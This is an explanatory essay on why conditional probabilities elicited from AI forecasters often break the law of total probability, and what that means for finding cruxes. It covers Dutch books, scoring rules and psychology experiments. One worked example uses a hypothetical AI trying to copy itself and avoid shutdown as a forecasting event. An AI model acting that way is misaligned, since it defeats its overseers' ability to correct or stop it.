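# Incoherence of elicited conditional probabilities in the search for cruxes

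## Conditional forecasts, cruxes and what consistency requires

A conditional forecast is the probability someone gives to one event, assuming that another event does or does not happen. Researchers who study disagreements about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) collect these forecasts because they will have to wait years to score the disputed predictions, which may be about 2035 or 2100. They use the forecasts to look for cruxes, which are nearer events whose outcomes would change the distant forecast. Identifying a crux requires a calculation with several probabilities from the same person, and the result is misleading when those probabilities contradict each other, as they often do.

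Ruth, a hypothetical forecaster, gives a 30% chance that transformative AI will arrive by the end of 2035. Transformative AI here means AI that changes the economy about as deeply as the industrial revolution did. A colleague gives it a 70% chance. Their forecasts alone don't explain why they disagree. They may expect different things to happen in the next few years, or they may expect the same things but draw different conclusions from them. To find out, a researcher picks a nearer event, such as AI systems carrying out most of the research at some leading AI company without human direction by the end of 2028. The researcher asks Ruth how likely this event is, how likely transformative AI by the end of 2035 would be if it happened, and how likely if it did not.

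The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which has run two studies of this kind on AI risk, calls the distant event the ultimate question, U. The nearer event is a candidate crux, C. A full set of answers consists of four numbers. P(U) and P(C) are the forecasts of U and C with nothing supposed. P(U|C) is the forecast of U given that C happens, and P(U|not-C) is the forecast of U given that C does not happen. C need not cause U. Ruth may give a high P(U|C) because C would help to bring U about, or because C would be a sign that the world was heading towards U anyway.

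Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, illustrate the use of conditional forecasts with two invented forecasters. U is human extinction due to AI by 2100, and C is "transformative" economic growth by 2030. One forecaster puts U at 1% and the other at 40%, but both put P(U|C) at 90% and P(U|not-C) below 1%. Nearly all of their disagreement is about C, which the first puts at 1% and the second at 44%. Once they learn whether C happened, they will nearly agree about U. If they had agreed about C and differed over both conditional forecasts, learning whether C happened would have resolved little of their disagreement. A forum essay on joint work with Rajashree Agrawal, *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, recommends conditional forecasts for a similar reason, because they let two people see whether they disagree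 about how likely a factor is or about how much it matters.

LessWrong's *Double Crux* describes a discussion technique in which "crux" has an older and stricter sense. Suppose two people disagree about whether a lake is safe to swim in because one thinks there are crocodiles in the water and the other thinks there are none. Either would change their mind about swimming if persuaded about the crocodiles. In terms of probabilities, this is close to the extreme case in which one conditional forecast is 0% and the other 100%. Questions about AI rarely come near that extreme, so Rosenberg and colleagues treat being a crux as a matter of degree. They judge it by how far the answer to C would move a person's forecast of U in expectation, which they measure as value of information. A very unlikely event that would move the forecast a great deal may score poorly on that measure, and they call it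 a "red flag" instead.

### The law of total probability

U can happen in exactly two ways, with C or without it. The two ways exclude each other, so their probabilities add:

P(U) = P(U and C) + P(U and not-C)

The probability that C and U both happen is the probability of C multiplied by the probability of U given C. The same goes for not-C. Substituting both products gives the law of total probability:

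P(U) = P(C)P(U|C) + P(not-C)P(U|not-C)

Here P(not-C) is 1 - P(C). A set of stated probabilities is coherent when it agrees with the rules of probability. These four numbers are coherent when each lies between 0% and 100% and together they satisfy the law.

Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of consistent forecasts. Alice puts the chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI by 2100 (U) at 20%. She thinks it 35% likely that by 2030 AI will show behaviour aimed at copying itself and avoiding shutdown (C), and if it does, her forecast of catastrophe is 28%. Cases in which C happens therefore contribute 35% of 28%, or 9.8 percentage points, to her 20%. The other 10.2 points must come from the 65% of cases in which C doesn't happen, so P(U|not-C) is 10.2 divided by 65, or 15.7%.

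This is also the only figure that makes the expected changes in Alice's forecast cancel. If C happens, which she gives a 35% chance, her forecast rises by 8 points, for an expected rise of 2.8 points. If C does not happen, which has a 65% chance, her forecast falls by 4.3 points, for an expected fall of 2.8 points. These always cancel for a coherent forecaster, because someone who expected to be more worried, on average, after learning whether C happens would have reason to be more worried already. P(U) must therefore lie between the two conditional forecasts, so if C would raise the forecast, not-C must lower it.

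Ruth has said that P(U) is 30%. She answers the other three questions by putting P(C) at 50%, P(U|C) at 60% and P(U|not-C) at 20%. Her four answers are inconsistent, although none of them looks odd and 30% lies between 20% and 60%. In a hundred equally likely futures, C happens in 50, and U happens in 60% of those, which makes 30. C doesn't happen in the other 50, and U happens in 20% of those, which makes 10 more. Her last three answers therefore imply that P(U) is 40%, not the 30% she gave first.

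The total-probability gap is the right side of the law, computed from a person's stated numbers, minus their stated P(U). Ruth's gap is 10 percentage points. She also expects her forecast to rise by this amount when she learns about C, since it is equally likely to rise 30 points or fall 10, which averages to a rise of 10.

Something has to change, and any one of the four numbers could do the changing alone:

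- P(U) could go up from 30% to 40%. On this reading Ruth's first answer was too low, and thinking about C brought out what she really expects.
- P(C) could come down from 50% to 25%. She was right about what C would mean and overrated its chances.
- P(U|C) could come down from 60% to 40%. C then matters half as much as she said, since the two conditional forecasts now lie 20 points apart where they were 40 apart.
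- P(U|not-C) could come down from 20% to 0%. C then matters more than she said, because without it there would be no transformative AI by 2035 at all.

These would be four people with different beliefs. One regards C as indispensable, and another as a moderately useful sign. The law shows that Ruth's answers conflict, but not which answer is at fault. *The promise of conditional forecasting* describes a forecaster who first says that P(U) is "like 10%", then considers a related event and finds that the algebra gives 13%. The essay treats the new figure as a clarification of what the forecaster thought. It also treats this sort of inconsistency as information, because if considering C changed the forecast, C was worth considering. This approach trusts the other three numbers and revises P(U), which may often be right, particularly if the first answer was a quick guess. But the arithmetic doesn't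 favour revising P(U) over revising another number, and a person who has thought about U for years and C for one minute might sensibly keep P(U) and revise the other numbers.

### What three answers can and cannot reveal

Asking four questions about every candidate crux is laborious, and both FRI studies asked three. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, collected P(U), P(C) and P(U|C) from their forecasters. Rosenberg and colleagues did the same and worked out P(U|not-C) afterwards, as with Alice's 15.7%. Rearranging the law gives the formula:

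P(U|not-C) = (P(U) - P(C)P(U|C)) / (1 - P(C))

A value calculated this way is an imputed conditional. The calculation is valid for anyone whose answers are coherent. Two yes-or-no events can combine in four ways (both happen, only C, only U, neither), and the probabilities of these combinations must add up to 100%, so three suitable numbers determine the rest. A fourth answer adds no information if the person is coherent, but Ruth's fourth answer revealed her contradiction, and a researcher who does not ask for one gives up most of the test of coherence.

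Suppose that nobody had asked Ruth for P(U|not-C). Her other answers, 30%, 50% and 60%, are coherent, and the formula gives (30 - 30) / 50 = 0% for the missing one. The researcher would then record that Ruth thinks transformative AI by 2035 is impossible without C, although she would have said 20% if asked. The 10-point gap would not appear in the data, because the formula puts all of it into the estimate of P(U|not-C).

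An imputed conditional always satisfies the law because it is calculated from the law. The answers can still contradict each other only if the imputed value falls below 0% or above 100%. Ruling out each case puts a limit on the three stated numbers.

For the lower limit, the imputed value is negative when the top of the fraction is negative. To avoid that, the answers must satisfy

P(C)P(U|C) ≤ P(U)

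This is the conjunction bound. The left side is the probability that C and U both happen, which cannot exceed the probability that U happens. If Ruth had said 70% for P(U|C), the left side would have been 35%, above the P(U) of 30%, and the imputed conditional would have been -10%.

For the upper limit, the imputed value exceeds 100% when the top of the fraction is larger than the bottom. To avoid that, P(U) - P(C)P(U|C) must not exceed 1 - P(C), and moving the terms around gives

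P(C)(1 - P(U|C)) ≤ 1 - P(U)

The left side is now the probability that C happens and U does not, and the right side is the probability that U does not happen. The upper limit is therefore the conjunction bound again, with not-U in place of U. A forecaster who gave P(C) as 50%, P(U|C) as 60% and P(U) as 90% would violate it. These forecasts imply a 20% probability that C happens and U does not, but only a 10% probability that U does not happen. The imputed conditional would be 120%.

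Breaking either limit implies a reversed conditional probability above 100%. For the conjunction bound, this is P(C|U), the probability that C happened given that U did, which equals P(C)P(U|C) / P(U). Ruth's actual answers put it at exactly 100%. If she had answered 70% for P(U|C), she would have implied that C came first in 117% of the futures with transformative AI by 2035. For the upper limit, it is P(C|not-U), which is 200% in the example given for that limit.

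Taken together, the two limits say how much freedom three answers leave:

P(C)P(U|C) ≤ P(U) ≤ P(C)P(U|C) + 1 - P(C)

The width of the permitted range for P(U) equals the probability that C does not happen. With Ruth's P(C) of 50% and P(U|C) of 60%, any P(U) from 30% to 80% would pass, but only 40% is consistent with her full set of answers. The test is even weaker when C is unlikely. With P(C) at 5% and P(U|C) at 60%, any P(U) from 3% to 98% passes.

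The test is more restrictive for people who think U very improbable. Dividing the conjunction bound by P(C) shows that P(U|C) can be at most P(U)/P(C). Ruth's 60%, for instance, is the highest P(U|C) consistent with her P(U) of 30% and P(C) of 50%. Rosenberg and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the sceptics in their study, whose median forecast of an AI catastrophe was about 0.1%. A forecaster at 0.1% cannot coherently expect more than a 10% chance of ever moving above 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% forecast already contributes the whole 0.1%. McCaslin and colleagues give a more extreme example, a man whose P(U) is one in a million. To be coherent, he must put the chance of learning something that raises his forecast to 0.1% at no more than one in a thousand.

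McCaslin and colleagues built a check of this kind into their survey, but it covers only the conjunction bound. Leaving out the upper limit did almost no harm for their purposes. Their superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on short-range questions, put the chance of extinction due to AI by 2100 at 0.25% on average. With that forecast, a person would break the upper limit only by putting the chance of C happening without U above 99.75%. In a dispute about timelines, where some people put transformative AI by a given year at 90% or more, the upper limit rules out many more answers. Their condition also uses a strict inequality, so it would have flagged Ruth's answers, which make the two sides equal at 30%. If she had answered 59% instead of 60%, she would have passed the check with an imputed conditional of 1%.

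### Why coherence is worth wanting

There are two classic arguments that incoherence is a real fault, even when people are forecasting something as uncertain as AI in 2035. Both go back to the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti.

One argument for coherence treats a person's probabilities as prices at which they will either buy or sell bets. A conditional forecast is then the price of a conditional bet. *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, explains that such a bet has a value of zero if the condition fails, because the buyer gets the money back. If the prices are incoherent, an opponent can combine bets so that the person loses money however things turn out. The idea appears in passing in earlier work by the philosopher Frank Ramsey, and the term "coherent" comes from de Finetti's *La prévision* (1937).

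In Ruth's package, she sells for $30 a ticket that pays $100 if U happens. She pays $60 for a $100 ticket on U given C, $20 for a $100 ticket on U given not-C, and $20 for a ticket that pays $40 if C happens. Every price agrees with her stated probabilities. Her gains and losses in dollars are as follows.

| What happens | Ticket on U (sold) | U given C (bought) | U given not-C (bought) | Ticket on C (bought) | Total |
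|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C and U | -70 | +40 | 0 | +20 | -10 |
| C, no U | +30 | -60 | 0 | +20 | -10 |
| U, no C | -70 | 0 | +80 | -20 | -10 |
| Neither | +30 | 0 | -20 | -20 | -10 |

She loses $10 in every case, which equals her total-probability gap of 10 points on a $100 ticket. If her prices were coherent, no finite set of bets at those prices could guarantee a loss, as Lehman and Kemeny proved independently in 1955.

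How much the argument proves is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* (a "Dutch book" is a package of bets that guarantees a loss) points out that the loss may never happen. Ruth may never meet a clever opponent, and if she does, she can decline to bet. The opponent could also take the wrong side of each bet by mistake, and then Ruth would be certain to win $10. So incoherence cannot be a fault merely because it costs money. A more modest reading seems defensible, in which the package shows that Ruth has put two different prices on the same thing. She sells U whole for $30 and in effect buys it in pieces for $40. That is a problem for anyone who wants to know what she believes about U, even if no money changes hands.

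As Schervish and colleagues recount, de Finetti worried that people who bet might adjust the prices they announce to what they guess about their opponent. His other argument replaces the opponent with a scoring rule, a formula that assigns a penalty to a forecast once the outcome is known. The best-known is the Brier score, which squares the distance between the forecast and the truth, counting an event that happened as 1 and one that did not as 0. Forecasters minimize their expected Brier penalty by announcing what they believe, and scoring rules with this property are called proper. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Seiringer and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of someone who believes that an event is 60% likely. Announcing 60% gives an expected penalty of 0.24, and announcing 65% gives 0.2425. If the penalty were the plain distance instead of its square, the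 same exaggeration would lower the expected penalty from 0.48 to 0.47.

Predd and colleagues prove that under any continuous proper scoring rule, with penalties added up over the events, for every incoherent forecast there is a coherent one that does better in every possible outcome. Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, examines exactly which rules have this property. The theorem of Predd and colleagues covers unconditional forecasts, and Schervish and colleagues extend it to conditional ones, which incur a penalty only if their condition comes true.

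One such rival to Ruth states 34.6% for P(U), 48% for P(C), 55.4% for P(U|C) and 15.4% for P(U|not-C). These probabilities satisfy the law of total probability, and the two forecasters' Brier penalties compare as follows.

| What happens | Ruth's penalty | Rival's penalty |
|---|---|---|
| C and U | 0.900 | 0.897 |
| C, no U | 0.700 | 0.697 |
| U, no C | 1.380 | 1.374 |
| Neither | 0.380 | 0.374 |

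The rival's penalty is only slightly lower than Ruth's, but it is lower in every outcome, and Ruth can see this today without knowing anything about how AI will develop. The rival differs from her on all four numbers. Changing only one number could not achieve the same result, because it always increases the penalty in some outcome. For example, raising P(U) to 40% increases her penalty if U does not happen. So the theorem guarantees that a better coherent set exists, but it gives no reason to prefer any of the four single-number repairs over the others.

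Coherence also does not show which of several coherent forecasters to believe. Predd and colleagues show that for any two different coherent forecasts, each does better than the other in some outcome. The two invented forecasters who gave extinction 1% and 40% were both coherent, but they cannot both be close to the truth. Coherence can also take very little thought. A person who answers 30% to every question about U, whatever the supposition, satisfies the law for any P(C) but may not have thought about C.

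Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025) distinguish coherence from accuracy, which they call correspondence, but cite recent evidence that more coherent forecasts tend to be more accurate. A plausible reason is that people who are careful with probabilities are also careful about other things. If so, adjusting Ruth's numbers to satisfy the law would not by itself give her the judgement of someone whose numbers satisfied it from the start.

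## Experiments on whether people obey the law of total probability

Ruth's contradictory answers are invented, but psychologists have found similar contradictions in experiments. Only a few have asked the same person for all four probabilities that Ruth gave. Others have tested a single step in the derivation of the law, or inferred people's expectations from their choices. The results depend a lot on the kind of test. Students who state all four probabilities obey the law fairly well on average, though individual students often violate it by a wide margin. People do worse when they estimate the chance of two things happening together, or when one of two possibilities is easy to overlook.

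### Tests with stated probabilities

Costello and Watts (2016), in *A model of conditional probability judgment*, asked 62 computer science students in Dublin about the weather on a randomly selected day in Ireland. Each student saw five pairs of events, such as "cold" and "rainy", and two groups saw different pairs. For each pair, students estimated ten probabilities, including the probability of each event, of both together, and of each given that the other did or did not happen. The resulting 50 questions appeared in random order. Costello and Watts dropped two students who had given the same answer throughout.

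If we call one event in each pair U and the other C, we can use these answers to compute a total-probability gap for every student and pair. The gap averaged -2 points in one group and +2 in the other, near zero because positive and negative gaps offset each other. The standard deviation was 20 points in both groups, so a gap as large as Ruth's 10 points was not unusual.

The same students were much less consistent about events happening together. Their estimates of P(U and C) and P(U and not C) should have added up to their estimate of P(U), but the sum exceeded it by 25 points in one group and 28 in the other. Their estimates of P(U and C) also exceeded P(C) multiplied by P(U|C), by 14 and 10 points.

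Zhao, Shah and Osherson (2009), in *On the provenance of judgments of conditional probability*, had already found a large discrepancy of the same kind. They showed 45 Princeton students sets of 20 coloured triangles, squares and circles, in four one-second flashes, too brief for counting. After each set, a student answered one question, such as how likely a randomly chosen shape was to be red, to be a red square, or to be a square assuming that it was red. The researchers later showed the same set again with a different question, and apparently none of the students noticed. Dividing a student's estimate for "red square" by their estimate for "red" gives the conditional probability that those two answers imply.

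| True conditional probability | Average direct answer | Average implied by the other two answers |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 35% | 70% |
| 67% | 63% | 93% |
| 89% | 82% | 103% |

For 41 of the 45 students, the implied figure was higher than the direct judgment in at least seven of the twelve sets. A second group of 45 students produced gaps of 32 to 37 points. The direct conditional judgments were fairly accurate, typically about 10 points from the truth. The gaps came from the other two answers, because students overestimated the red squares in most sets and tended to underestimate the red shapes.

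Zhao and colleagues then asked 557 people, recruited online, about twelve pairs of future events. One pair has the same form as a crux question about AI. U is humans walking on Mars by 2050, and C is a merger of NASA with the European Space Agency by 2030. Each participant answered only one question about each pair, so the comparison is between group averages. These were 45% for C, 47% for C with U, 43% for C without U, and 50% for U given C. The averages for C with U and C without U therefore added up to 90%, twice the average for C itself. If the groups had been comparable and the people in them coherent, the two would have added up to the average for C. Over all twelve pairs, the average answer for U given C was 45%, while the other answers implied 91%.

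The discrepancy almost vanished when Zhao and colleagues divided by the sum of the two parts instead of by the stated P(C). This gave an implied figure of 50%, not reliably different from the direct 45%. People may judge U given C by comparing "C with U" to "C without U", although Zhao and colleagues caution that the formula may not describe the mental steps. Neither of the FRI studies asked for the chance of C and U together, so this error does not enter their imputed conditionals. It would if a researcher avoided conditional questions by asking for joint probabilities and dividing.

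In *The Probabilities of Unique Events*, 39 participants estimated the probability of each of two one-off events and of both happening. On 56% of trials, the three answers implied a negative probability for some outcome. The rate was 62% when the joint question came first and 51% when it came last. In *What makes intensional estimates of probabilities inconsistent?*, Khemlani, Lotstein and Johnson-Laird predicted that questions about events not happening and questions about conditional probabilities would lead to inconsistency. Their first two experiments confirmed the prediction about events not happening. A question about P(U|not-C) asks for a conditional probability and also involves an event not happening.

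Another test came closer to asking for all four numbers. *Reasoning with uncertain categories* (Murphy, Chen and Ross) describes how Zhao and Osherson (2010) asked people how likely Mr X was to buy a car, how likely if he won the lottery, and how likely if he did not. The answers fitted together reasonably well overall, but the unconditional estimate followed one of the conditional estimates much more closely than the other, usually the one for the event that the question was about. Zhao and Osherson were studying how people revise their forecasts when evidence makes C more or less likely without settling it. Richard Jeffrey's rule is to keep both conditional forecasts fixed and recalculate P(U) from the law with the new P(C), and the participants roughly conformed to it.

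People obey the law less well when evidence rules a possibility out. *Category-based updating* (Zhao and Osherson, 2013) illustrates this with Miss Marple, who is 70% sure that a man committed a crime and 18% sure that it was David. She then learns that David has an alibi. If she remains 70% sure that it was a man, her forecasts conflict. A man is certainly guilty if David is, so her original probability for a man should have been 18% of 100% plus 82% of 70%, which is 75.4%, not 70%. The coherent new figure is 63.4%. In the paper's first experiment, 41 Princeton students estimated which of eight objects had been drawn at random, and then learned that it was not a particular one of them. When the excluded object belonged to a group that had seemed likelier than the rest, students left the group's total probability unchanged in 57 of 131 trials. In 91 of the 131, their revised answers were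 closer to those implied by keeping the total fixed than to those implied by probability theory. When the excluded object belonged to the less likely group, their answers were closer to probability theory in 78 of 124 trials.

Someone forecasting AI could make Miss Marple's mistake by leaving the forecast of U unchanged when supposing that C fails, even though C was one of the ways U might have happened. The total-probability gap would then be positive.

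### Predictions from the likelier case alone

In everyday forecasting, nobody lists the possibilities first. Gregory Murphy and Brian Ross have studied since the 1990s whether people take account of a less likely possibility in that situation. *Implicit and Explicit Processes in Category-Based Induction*, by Chen, Ross and Murphy, describes the original design from 1994. Participants saw shapes that several children had supposedly drawn. They learned one feature of a new drawing, such as its shading, then predicted another, such as its shape, and rated how likely they were to be right. One child was the probable artist and another was a possible one. Murphy and Ross varied the possible child's drawings so that they made the predicted feature more likely in only one of two conditions. The ratings should have been higher in that condition, but in a variety of experiments they were not.

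Experiments with stories gave similar results. Participants read about a stranger at a house who was probably an estate agent but might be a burglar or, in another version, a cable repairman. When asked whether he would pay attention to the sturdiness of the doors, most people based their answers only on the possibility that he was an estate agent. In *Category-based predictions*, Ross and Murphy found that people relied on a single category even when the story stressed the uncertainty.

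Failing to find a difference between conditions is weak evidence about how any one person thinks, so Murphy and colleagues designed drawings for which considering only the likelier child leads to a different prediction than considering both. For example, Federico probably drew a new square, and he has drawn more striped figures than any other kind, so someone who considers only him will predict stripes. But Cyrus may have drawn it, and including his figures makes black the best guess. The 48 participants put the probability of the likelier child at just under 70%. Among participants who had only named and rated the likeliest child, 34% of predictions took both children into account, compared with 69% among those who had written down a probability for every child.

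Knowing the probabilities did not help. When Murphy and colleagues told people that one child was 67% likely and the other 33%, only 32% of predictions used both. Even when two children were equally likely, about half of the predictions used only one, which the participant had picked more or less arbitrarily. A control experiment suggested that about a third of the apparently correct predictions were slips, so roughly 25% of responses really combined the two cases. When Murphy and colleagues offered the correct reasoning as one of several explanations, participants chose it in fewer than half of their responses.

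Some researchers question whether people are this narrow. Papadopoulos and colleagues used similar drawings with Australian students and found that 98% of predictions in one experiment drew on all the children, according to Murphy and colleagues, who cannot explain the difference. The Psychonomic Society's *The uncompromising red of a Ferrari* describes Konovalova and Le Mens's objection that the earlier experiments were a poor test of the standard model of correct reasoning in these tasks. The model assumes that features are unrelated within a category, but in those experiments they were related. The objection applies less to the comparison of 34% with 69%, because both groups saw the same drawings.

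People can also combine possibilities without trying. Chen and colleagues found that participants who had to catch a moving object weighted the possible categories as probability theory requires, while participants who predicted its motion in words did not. Forecasts of U resemble the verbal task. Ruth may have considered only the likelier outcome for C when she gave her 30%. In that case, she first considered the other outcome when she answered the later questions.

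### Choices with and without an answer in hand

Other experiments compare the decisions people make after answering a question with the decisions they make when they aren't asked it. James Townsend and colleagues showed participants faces and asked them whether to "attack" or "withdraw". On some trials, participants first classified the face as a "good guy" or a "bad guy", and on others they only decided. *A quantum dynamic belief decision making model* (2017) reports that the experiment had 26 participants, each with 51 observations of classifying and deciding and 17 of deciding alone. The results below are from *An evidential Markov decision making model* (2017).

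| Face | Classified as bad | Attacked if "good" | Attacked if "bad" | Implied rate of attack | Rate when only deciding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 16% | 35% | 52% | 37% | 39% |
| Narrow | 83% | 41% | 63% | 59% | 69% |

The difference is statistically significant for narrow faces but not for wide ones. The 69% for narrow faces is also higher than either conditional rate, so no change in how often people classify narrow faces as bad could remove the conflict. *Applying Quantum Principles to Psychology* (2014) reports a weaker version of the same pattern. When participants only decided whether to attack, they attacked probable bad guys 62% of the time, compared with an implied 56%. After calling the face bad, they attacked 61% of the time. For probable good guys, the actual and implied rates were close, at 37% and 36%. *A Negation Quantum Decision Model to Predict the Interference Effect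 in Categorization* (2021) tabulates later experiments, including versions with smaller and larger rewards for attacking bad guys. The discrepancy is again mainly in narrow faces.

Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir found a more dramatic case in 1992, which they called the disjunction effect. Students imagined having just played a gamble with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. 69% would play again if they knew they had won, and 59% would if they knew they had lost, but only 36% would if they did not know which of the two had happened. In another problem, students who would have booked a holiday whether they had passed or failed an exam would pay to postpone the decision until they knew the result. Kühberger and colleagues (2001) failed to reproduce the effect with the gamble. Ziano and colleagues (2021), with 890 online participants, reproduced it for the holiday but not for the gamble.

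Choices are only indirect evidence about probabilities. A student who knows he lost may play again to win the money back, and one who knows he won may play again because he feels rich, but one who doesn't know the result has neither reason. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, people sometimes cooperate more when they don't know what the other player did. *Quantum Circuit Components for Cognitive Decision-Making* suggests that they may be giving the other player the benefit of the doubt. Neither pattern requires incoherent beliefs. The face experiment may have a similar explanation, since having to call someone a "bad guy" might itself change what a person does next.

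### What could explain the violations

The narrowest explanation is that people consider only the likelier outcome of C when they state P(U), and so in effect repeat their conditional forecast for that outcome. The gap would then equal the probability of the neglected outcome times the difference between the two conditional forecasts. It would be largest when P(C) is close to 50%, and its sign would change as P(C) crosses 50%.

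Costello and Watts explain the errors by random noise in otherwise sound reasoning, an account they first gave in *Surprisingly Rational* (2012). On this account people estimate a probability by recalling a sample of past episodes and counting those in which the event occurred, but they misread each episode with some probability d. An event with true frequency p then gets an average estimate of

(1 - 2d)p + d

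This moves every estimate towards 50%. If d is 10%, an event that happened in 10% of episodes gets an average estimate of 18%. To answer a conditional question, people first pick out the episodes with C and then count how many of those include U, and they can misread episodes at both steps.

Despite these distortions, the law of total probability is one of the identities that the noise model predicts will hold on average. Suppose that, based on someone's memories, P(C) is 50%, P(U|C) is 60% and P(U|not-C) is 20%, so P(U) is 40%. If d is 10%, the average answers are 50% for P(C), 54.8% for P(U|C), 29.2% for P(U|not-C) and 42% for P(U). These averages satisfy the law, since half of 54.8% plus half of 29.2% is exactly 42%. But C seems to matter less than it did in memory, because the two conditional forecasts are about 26 points apart instead of 40.

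The model also predicts that Bayes' rule will hold on average, as will the rule that P(A) plus P(B) equals the probability of both plus the probability of at least one. But it predicts that the estimates for U with C and U without C will add up to more than the estimate of U, on average by exactly d. In the example, the average estimates are 34% for U with C and 18% for U without C, which makes 52%, 10 points more than the average estimate of U. Each joint estimate is also higher than the product of P(C) or P(not-C) and the matching conditional forecast, on average by about half of d. Because these two differences add up to about d, the products can still sum to the average estimate of U, as the law of total probability requires.

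The Dublin students' answers fit this closely. Four identities predicted to be off by d were off by 23.5 points on average, and four predicted to be off by half of d were off by 12. Eight that were predicted to hold, including the law of total probability, had average deviations close to zero. For single weather pairs, 74 of the 80 averages were within 10 points of zero, so the overall averages weren't close to zero just because errors in different pairs cancelled out. If students had looked only at the likelier branch, the averages for pairs of strongly related events should have been further from zero. But the students had to think about both branches at some point in the 50 questions, and Murphy and colleagues' results suggest that this alone reduces one-branch reasoning.

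Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, in *The Bayesian Sampler*, also assume that people judge from samples, but they do not need to assume that people misread them. A small sample of imagined cases can give an extreme frequency, such as 0% when the event happens in none of eight, and a sensible person corrects for that. One way is to add one imaginary case with the event and one without it, so that none in eight becomes one in ten. This makes single estimates more accurate but makes the estimates less coherent with one another. The average predictions match those of the noise model for single and joint events but can differ for conditional questions. If people draw eight cases for each question and correct in this way, the average gap is zero when C is at 50%, slightly positive when an unlikely C would raise U, and slightly negative when a likely C would raise U.

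Quantum models borrow the mathematics of quantum theory without supposing that the brain is a quantum device. While C is unsettled, the person is in neither state of mind about it, and the two routes to U can reinforce or weaken each other. The law acquires an extra term:

P(U) = P(C)P(U|C) + P(not-C)P(U|not-C) + 2√(P(C)P(U|C)P(not-C)P(U|not-C)) × cos θ

The angle θ describes how the routes interact. At 90 degrees the interference term disappears and the ordinary law returns. An angle of about 75 degrees reproduces the 69% for narrow faces, whereas attention to one branch would give at most 63%. But wide faces need an angle close to 90 degrees, and a model whose angle can be set separately for every kind of face will fit most results. *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* (2026) defines an interference effect as a difference in the outcomes of one decision that depends on whether another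 came before it. An ordinary change of mind while answering about C also meets that definition.

The table shows the average gap that each explanation predicts for a forecaster who believes that P(U|C) is 60% and P(U|not-C) is 20%. The sampling column assumes eight cases per question and the correction just described.

| P(C) | Likelier branch only | Noise | A few samples | Quantum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
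| 10% | +4 points | 0 | +2.6 points | from -21 to +21 points |
| 45% | +18 points | 0 | +0.3 points | from -34 to +34 points |
| 90% | -4 points | 0 | -2.6 points | from -21 to +21 points |

Questions with C near 50% would therefore be a good test of one-branch reasoning. Noise and sampling are much harder to tell apart, and the Dublin averages of -2 and +2 do not distinguish them. Recent work has not settled the matter either. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* counts the tendency to rate two events together as more likely than one of them alone among the most reliable findings in the field, but treats the evidence that people's P(A) and P(not-A) fail to add up to 100% as less secure. Both judgements fit the noise model, which predicts that people will misjudge joint probabilities and that their P(A) and P(not-A) will add up to 100% on average.

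### From students to forecasters

Many of these experiments asked students about shapes, drawings or the weather, of which they had seen many examples. Inconsistency seems to grow as the questions move away from experience. The probabilities people gave for the two parts of an event added up to more than the probability they gave for the whole, by 7 to 13 percentage points for Zhao and colleagues' shapes, 20 to 28 for Irish weather, and 39 for the future events that Zhao and colleagues asked people about online. These figures estimate d in the noise model, and 39% is not far from the 50% at which an answer carries no information. The comparison is rough because the groups and procedures differed, but transformative AI is more like the future events, such as a space agency merger, than like the weather.

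Expertise may help. Murphy and colleagues cite work by Hayes and Chen in which experts were less likely to rely on a single category, though only within their own field. But nobody has had feedback on forecasts of AI in 2035, so it is unclear who has the relevant expertise. *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* also suggests that people with professional practice still need help. That study used problems from earlier research in which people's probabilities for a hypothesis and its opposite, given the same evidence, added up to about 92% on average. The earlier research had attributed such errors to the inverse fallacy, which is confusing P(U|C) with P(C|U).

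Expert forecasters also answer under easier conditions. Zhao and colleagues arranged their sets so that students did not notice the connection between questions, and Costello and Watts shuffled 50 questions together. A forecaster who answers three questions about one candidate crux in a row can compare the answers and correct them.

Very low forecasts are the clearest sign that some experts differ from the students. In the noise model an average answer can't fall below d, so people with the students' d of about 23.5% would put even an impossible event at 23.5% on average. McCaslin and colleagues' superforecasters put extinction due to AI at 0.25% on average. The sampling model also has trouble producing such a low forecast. With one imaginary case on each side, a person would have to imagine 398 futures, none of them with extinction, to arrive at 0.25%. Any inconsistency in such forecasts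 must come from much smaller errors or from a different process. Errors as large as the students' could still go unnoticed when one person puts transformative AI by 2035 at 30% and another puts it at 70%.

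## Base-rate neglect and the confusion of P(U|C) with P(C|U)

The Dublin students' errors mostly cancelled out when Costello and Watts averaged them. Some other errors push answers in a consistent direction, so asking more people does not remove them. Forecasters may judge P(U|C) by how well C fits a story that ends in U, and give too little weight to how unlikely they thought U was before supposing C, which is called base-rate neglect. People may similarly neglect P(C) when they suggest cruxes, picking an event because it would be dramatic without considering how likely it is. They can also commit the inverse fallacy, giving P(C|U) when asked for P(U|C).

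### How far one event can move a forecast

Omar, another hypothetical forecaster, gives transformative AI by the end of 2035 a 10% chance. He gives a 30% chance that AI systems will carry out most of the research at some leading company by the end of 2028, and says he would raise his forecast to 60% if that happened. These three numbers cannot all be right, even though a company that has automated most of its research does sound like the start of a story about transformative AI.

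Bayes' rule, which says how far evidence should move a belief, is easiest to apply here in terms of odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The rule is

P(U|C) / P(not-U|C) = P(U) / P(not-U) × P(C|U) / P(C|not-U)

The left side is the odds of U once C has happened. The first fraction on the right is the odds of U beforehand, and the second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely C is in futures with U than in futures without it. Omar's odds rise from 1/9 to 60/40, or 1.5, so his likelihood ratio has to be 13.5.

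No event that Omar considers 30% likely could have that ratio. His estimates imply that in a hundred equally likely futures, C happens in 30, and U happens in 60% of those, or 18. But he expects U in only ten of the hundred. This breaks the conjunction bound, since P(C|U) would have to be 180%. Even if C came first in all ten futures with U, it would also happen in 20 of the 90 without U. The likelihood ratio would then be 4.5, and his forecast would rise to 33%. For C to move him to 60%, its probability could be at most 16.7%.

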